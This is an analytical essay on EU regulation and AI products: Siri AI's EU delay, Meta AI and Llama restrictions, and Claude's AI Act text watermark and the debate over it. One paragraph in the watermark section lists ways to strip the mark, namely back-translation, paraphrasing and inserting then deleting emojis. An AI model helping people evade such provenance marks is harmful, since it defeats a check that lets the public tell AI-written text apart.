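Apple's security argument is also harder to accept in full because Mac users can already let outside programs read their files and control other apps, yet Apple considers the Mac safe enough for Siri AI. Apple could answer that phones hold more sensitive data and have far more users. The comparison doesn't show whether the Commission was asking too much or Apple was offering too little.

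### The position at the end of 2026

After a company briefing when Apple announced the delay, Gruber (2026) was convinced that Siri AI would never reach the EU unless one side gave in. The tone has improved since. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, held a video call on 30 June, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* that Siri AI stayed blocked. Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September. A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Apple's first AI features reach China in December, after a two-year wait* that most of the year's other new features had come to the EU on schedule, but that people familiar with the matter could not say whether or when Siri AI would follow.

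On 13 October Apple added to its small print that it was working "constructively" with the EU to find a way forward (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*). The same day it announced the HomeView, a home tablet built around Siri AI, which it does not sell in the EU. In early November mobiFlip relayed a journalist's impression from an Apple event that the outlook was more optimistic than the small print suggested, and guessed that the release would come in spring 2027. Apple's list of announcements about its AI features up to 13 November includes no launch on EU iPhones.

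Observers offer explanations other than cost. According to van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman thinks Apple is using the delay to pressure the Commission, and he considered another five months the best case. mobiFlip suspects that Siri AI isn't finished, since it is still a test version that lacks many languages, and that the EU is convenient to blame. This can't fully explain the delay, because Apple offers the unfinished version on European Macs and on iPhones elsewhere. Gurman's explanation is harder to rule out. If he is right, the length of the delay depends partly on what Apple hopes to win in the negotiations.

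In China, by contrast, Apple planned to launch its 2024 AI features in December 2026, two years after the United States. Constantin reports that to win approval, Apple trained a separate model with help from Alibaba, accepted a filter that lets the government approve updates, and dropped image generation. The Chinese launch does not include Siri AI. Apple will evidently build a regional version when it wants the market enough. Beijing demanded control over what the AI produces, whereas Brussels wants Apple to share its advantage with competitors. Apple may lose more by meeting the second demand, even if the engineering is no harder.

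The public summary of Thompson's June 2026 Update on Siri AI doesn't reveal whether he blames Apple, the Commission or both.

### Meta AI and the Llama models

Meta's trouble began in spring 2024, when it told European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would train its AI models on adults' public posts. It relied on its "legitimate interest" instead of asking for consent. The privacy group noyb complained to data-protection authorities in eleven countries. On 14 June, Meta said it would pause the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which was acting on behalf of its European counterparts.

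Meta also shelved the European launch of Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. It argued that without local data it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience". Shelving the launch was a business judgement, because the regulator's request not to train on Europeans' posts did not prevent Meta from releasing an assistant trained on other data.

A month later Meta told Axios that it would withhold its next multimodal Llama model from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Llama is a family of models that developers can download and run themselves. The multimodal versions handle images as well as text, and the text-only versions remained available. Axios reported that Meta's problem was the GDPR's treatment of training data, not the AI Act, which was not yet in force. Yet Meta planned to release the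 model in Britain, which has nearly the same data-protection law. Meta said EU regulators were taking longer to interpret the EU's version. When the multimodal Llama 3.2 models came out in September 2024, the licence gave no rights to developers based in the EU, though Europeans could still use other companies' products built on the models. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same restriction.

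In March 2025, Meta finally brought Meta AI to 41 European countries, releasing the assistant it had described as second-rate. The assistant offered text chat in six languages, without the image tools available to Americans, and Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on data from EU users.

The dispute over training ended soon afterwards. The EU's joint board of data-protection authorities had issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024, which Meta took as support for its approach. The Irish regulator let the plan go ahead after Meta improved its notices and objection form. A court in Cologne then refused a consumer group's request for an injunction. The group had also argued that the training breached the DMA's limits on combining data, but the court provisionally found that it did not. Meta began training on public European posts on 27 May 2025, and in November it brought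 Vibes, its feed of AI-generated videos, to Europe.

Meta's nine-month delay fits Thompson's prediction that Europe would get fewer new features, or get them later. It fits his explanation less well, because Meta did not have to open its assistant to competitors, and the European launch went ahead two months before training on European posts began. Meta complained mainly that it could not find out quickly what the law allowed. Regulators could have fixed that by answering faster, without any change to the GDPR.

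Thompson seems to have written little about the case. His July 2024 essay appeared more than three weeks after Meta's pause but discusses only the company's advertising. No title from February 2025 to October 2026 on his index of posts about the EU mentions Meta AI, although he may have covered it for subscribers under another heading.

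## The AI Act and Claude's text watermark

Thompson's 2024 essay was mostly about competition law, but it ended with the AI Act. When negotiators agreed on the law on 8 December 2023, Thierry Breton tweeted that it was "a launchpad for EU startups and researchers". Thompson replied in Stratechery that a launchpad without a rocket is "just a burned out piece of concrete". He argued that a government can regulate only what somebody builds, and that the EU builds nothing important in technology.

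He exaggerated how little Europe builds. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The AI Act also applies to anyone who sells AI in Europe, wherever they develop it, so the EU can regulate American models as long as their makers want European customers.

In a footnote, Thompson made one exception for the French start-up Mistral, whose language models he called "compelling". He feared that the French competition case against Nvidia could be fatal to Mistral. In September 2025, more than a year later, ASML led a €1.7 billion investment that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. Investors were evidently willing to back a European AI company after the AI Act became law, but this doesn't prove Breton right, because Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had joined other European business leaders that July in asking the EU to pause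 the law's main duties for two years.

### The case against early regulation

Thompson set out his general view of AI regulation in *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, a free 2023 Stratechery article. It criticized President Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

The article contrasts how Bill Gates and Steve Jobs answered in 2007 when asked what a phone would do in five years. Gates listed functions and still put a Windows device at the centre of people's lives. Jobs said he didn't know, because people kept inventing things. Thompson thinks governments repeat Gates's mistake when they write rules for a technology whose uses nobody has found yet. He accepts that regulation has a role, but says it works best after the invention, as an editor works on a finished draft.

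He also suspected the leading companies of wanting rules that would keep out challengers. Earlier in 2023 many AI researchers and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Thompson saw self-interest in the pattern of signatories, counting 81 from Google, 30 from OpenAI and 15 from Anthropic, but only two junior ones from Meta and none from Apple or Amazon. He attributed OpenAI's signatures to its lead and Google's to its slowness in releasing products, but a theory that gives both leaders and laggards a motive to sign is hard to disprove. He also wrote that companies could exceed the order's limits on model size if they were "registered and approved", but the order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, not to seek approval.

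Part of the AI Act's history supports him. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during negotiations. The duty to mark AI-generated text is a weaker example of premature regulation, because ChatGPT had been on the market for more than three and a half years when the duty took effect, and Google was already marking text from its Gemini app.

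### What the law requires and what Anthropic announced

The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that the duty in Article 50(2) to mark AI output took effect on 2 August 2026. The law does not prescribe a technique. A study for the European Commission (2026) assessed text-marking methods by how well they identify AI text, survive editing, work across subjects, let outsiders check the result and allow one detector to serve every provider. It called the existing techniques "promising".

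A voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content sets out the practical details, and companies sign it to show how they will comply. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, had signed it by August. According to Thompson's summary, which Gruber quotes from the subscriber-only Update, the code covers text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words). Providers must forbid users from removing the mark, and it should survive ordinary handling such as copying, scanning and translation.

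Anthropic first announced its plan to watermark Claude's text on a support page that did not say how the watermark would work. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’* (2026) called the page "infuriatingly opaque" and guessed on 11 August that Anthropic would hide invisible characters in the text. Three days later, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explained that the watermark is a statistical pattern in Claude's choice of words and adds no characters. Anthropic produces it with a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024.

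Suppose Claude has written "The weather today was cold and", and the model gives "overcast" a probability of 80% and "grey" 20%. In a simplified version of the method, the software draws two candidates at those odds. Both are "overcast" 64% of the time and both are "grey" 4% of the time, so the software uses that word. In the other 32% of cases, it uses a secret key and the few preceding words to give each candidate a 0 or a 1, effectively at random. A 1 beats a 0, and ties are settled at random. Each word is equally likely to win, so "grey" still appears 4% + 16% = 20% of the time. But in 58% of all cases, instead of 50%, the chosen word has a 1. A detector with the same key recalculates each word's number and counts the 1s. Over 100 such choices, the count would average about 50 in unmarked text and 58 in marked text, a gap that chance could easily produce. Over 1,000 choices, the averages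 would be 500 and 580, and unmarked text would almost never reach 580. The real system runs many rounds for each word, so detection needs much less text.

The detector doesn't need the user's prompt, since the numbers depend only on the key and the neighbouring words. The mark is weak in text where Claude has little choice of words. After "2 + 2 =", for example, both candidates are almost certainly "4", so the key can't affect the result. Code and factual passages allow less choice than an essay, and a text that Claude only proofread may contain too few of its own words for the mark to be detected.

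By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that carry the watermark, including several released before the law's deadline. In six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. Detection is open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, and to some business customers.

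### The dispute over quality

On 12 August, two days before Anthropic explained its method, Thompson told non-subscribers that watermarking was "a terrible idea, first and foremost for philosophical reasons", but those reasons are not public. The title of the Update calls watermarking "Worse Than It Seems".

John Gruber makes a much fuller objection in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, published on Daring Fireball. He argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing and that a writer always wants the best word, so a system that sometimes picks words to embed a hidden signal must sometimes pick a worse one. He also objects on principle to a writing tool whose choices depend on anything other than his needs.

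Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who proposed an early version of the technique while working at OpenAI in 2022, thinks Gruber has misunderstood the mathematics. He argues in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that a language model's answer was always one sample from a huge number of roughly equally good ones, so there was no single original for the watermark to spoil. Software engineer Sean Goedecke makes the same point with probabilities in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, writing that if Claude would choose "grey" 20% of the time without a watermark, it will choose it 20% of the time with one.

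They are right about the method Anthropic describes. Gruber's account relies on a different technique, which sorts words into "green" and "red" lists and makes the green ones more likely. That does change the odds and can make the writing worse. The confusion is understandable, because Google's web page on SynthID says that it "adjusts these probability scores".

Google also compared user ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked text, using about 20 million Gemini responses. Watermarked responses got a thumbs-up 0.01 percentage points more often and a thumbs-down 0.02 points less often, and both differences could easily be chance. Gruber replies that nobody gives a thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" instead of "pineapple". He's right that ratings are a crude measure of style, but the argument from probabilities doesn't depend on them.

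His objection on principle still holds, but it applies to much more than watermarks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that companies already shape their models in many ways that don't serve the individual customer, for example to obey laws or prevent harm.

### Who gets caught

A stronger criticism is that the mark will expose honest users and miss dishonest ones. If someone writes an article in German and asks Claude to translate it, the English version carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. Developer James Padolsey, whom Gruber quotes, says Anthropic has ignored distinctions the law tried to preserve. Article 50(2) does exempt AI that only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change what the user supplied.

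The mark is also easy to remove. Aaronson suggests translating the text into French and back, having another model paraphrase it, or asking the original model to put an emoji between every two words and then deleting the emojis. CREATe, a British research centre for copyright law, notes that text is much harder to protect than images because people constantly edit, combine and reformat it for legitimate reasons.

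OpenAI has published figures for its own text watermark, textGrain. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

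A university might check 10,000 essays, including 1,000 that ChatGPT wrote and students then edited, changing a quarter of the words in each. At those rates, the detector would flag 170 of the 1,000 and 90 of the 9,000 essays that students wrote themselves, so about a third of the accused students would be innocent. The university could demand stronger evidence before accusing anyone, but it would then catch even fewer cheats.

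Mowshowitz expects few people to bother removing the watermark. Anyone can already run AI text through Pangram, a commercial detector that looks for typical AI phrasing, and revise it until it passes, yet in his experience almost nobody does. His guess is reasonable for lazy students but less reliable for people engaged in organised fraud or propaganda, who have more reason to make the effort.

Aaronson still welcomed the change and thanked the EU. He says OpenAI's leaders had declined to use his scheme mainly because they feared that customers would leave for a competitor without watermarks. If every company faces that fear, a rule that binds them all can get them to do something that none would do alone. Google's example weakens this argument somewhat, since it began marking Gemini's text in 2024, before the duty applied.

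### Why Anthropic marks text worldwide

Unlike Apple with Siri AI, Anthropic withheld nothing from Europe and changed its product everywhere. This is an example of the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread worldwide because companies prefer to run one product. Thompson's 2024 essay attributes the effect to the savings from a single code base, so separate EU versions like Apple's would weaken it.

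The watermark fits Thompson's reasoning about costs, since Anthropic says it needs no extra tokens and barely affects speed. With a compliance cost that low, staying out of a European market that Goedecke puts at $60 billion would make no commercial sense. The watermark counts against Thompson only if he meant that any new EU rule drives products away.

Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it does not "yet have a durable way to scope it by region". AI researcher Sebastian Raschka found this puzzling, because the watermark works as the model generates text and does not require a separate model. Anthropic could in principle switch it on for European users alone.

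OpenAI soon did roughly that. On 5 October, it published *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which announced a watermark for eligible users in the EU of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Developers who buy access to its models can switch the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that OpenAI has not said whether it will extend the default beyond Europe.

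A company can technically limit a watermark to EU users in its own apps, but this is harder when other businesses build on its model. A company in Texas might use Claude to write text for readers in Berlin, and Anthropic would see only the customer in Texas. OpenAI has left such customers to work out their own obligations, whereas Anthropic marks these customers' text even when they use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

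It is less clear whether an EU-only mark satisfies the law. Goedecke, who stresses that he isn't a lawyer, reads the AI Act as covering any service offered in the EU, including the text it generates for people elsewhere. A correspondent of Raschka's adds that a provider can't know where a text will end up, so it can comply reliably only by marking everything. Raschka finds that too strict. He says nobody would forbid a drug company to sell a medicine in the United States because someone might export it to Europe. OpenAI's lawyers presumably find a regional mark defensible, but only a regulator or a court can settle the question.

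OpenAI's choice also shows that the Brussels effect can be fragile. Gruber had urged OpenAI to promise that ChatGPT would never watermark text unless asked, and to send anyone who wanted secret marks to Claude. If customers outside Europe agree with him, Anthropic has a reason to find its "durable way" of limiting the mark to the EU. Mowshowitz thinks that if Brussels ever demanded ideological censorship, American companies would at least threaten to block European users.

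### Did new AI companies stay away?

The main American chatbots had all reached the EU before Thompson predicted that new companies would stay away:

| Chatbot | First public release | Opened in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | November 2022 | November 2022 |
| Bard, now Gemini (Google) | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | July 2023 | May 2024 |

These dates can't confirm or refute a prediction from July 2024, but they make it look less likely. Thompson expected young companies with no European users to lose to stay away, yet Anthropic, which was such a company, entered two months before his essay. The ten-month wait for Claude does fit his milder claim that Europeans get products later. The AI Act can't have restricted any of these launches directly, because it was not yet in force. But under data-protection law, Italy's regulator forced ChatGPT offline there for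 about a month in 2023, and questions from the Irish regulator delayed Bard.

The Chinese company DeepSeek entered later. Its chatbot became popular in Europe in January 2025, and Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data that same month. DeepSeek had not waited for regulators' approval, which suggests that a foreign start-up may enter first and deal with the law afterwards. Such a list would not include companies that quietly decided against entering Europe.

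Companies' responses to the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, also indicate how they see the AI Act. This code is separate from the one on watermarks and covers documentation, copyright and the safety of the most powerful models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and demands that went beyond the law.

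Thompson could point out that many of the signatures on the 2023 statement also came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta largely stayed out of both the statement and the code. That fits his suspicion that leading companies welcome rules their challengers can't afford. Mistral's signature fits it less well, since Mistral is a challenger. Meta stayed in Europe after refusing the code, launching its AI video feed there four months later, and must still comply with the AI Act.

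The best evidence for Thompson's criticism would be a product that a company withheld expressly because of the AI Act. Mowshowitz says that some AI services have already blocked European users over "similar issues", but he does not name the services or the laws. In the four cases involving Apple and Meta, the main obstacles were the DMA and the GDPR. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were postponed and have not begun, so companies have not yet had to decide whether to sell such systems in Europe under the full rules.
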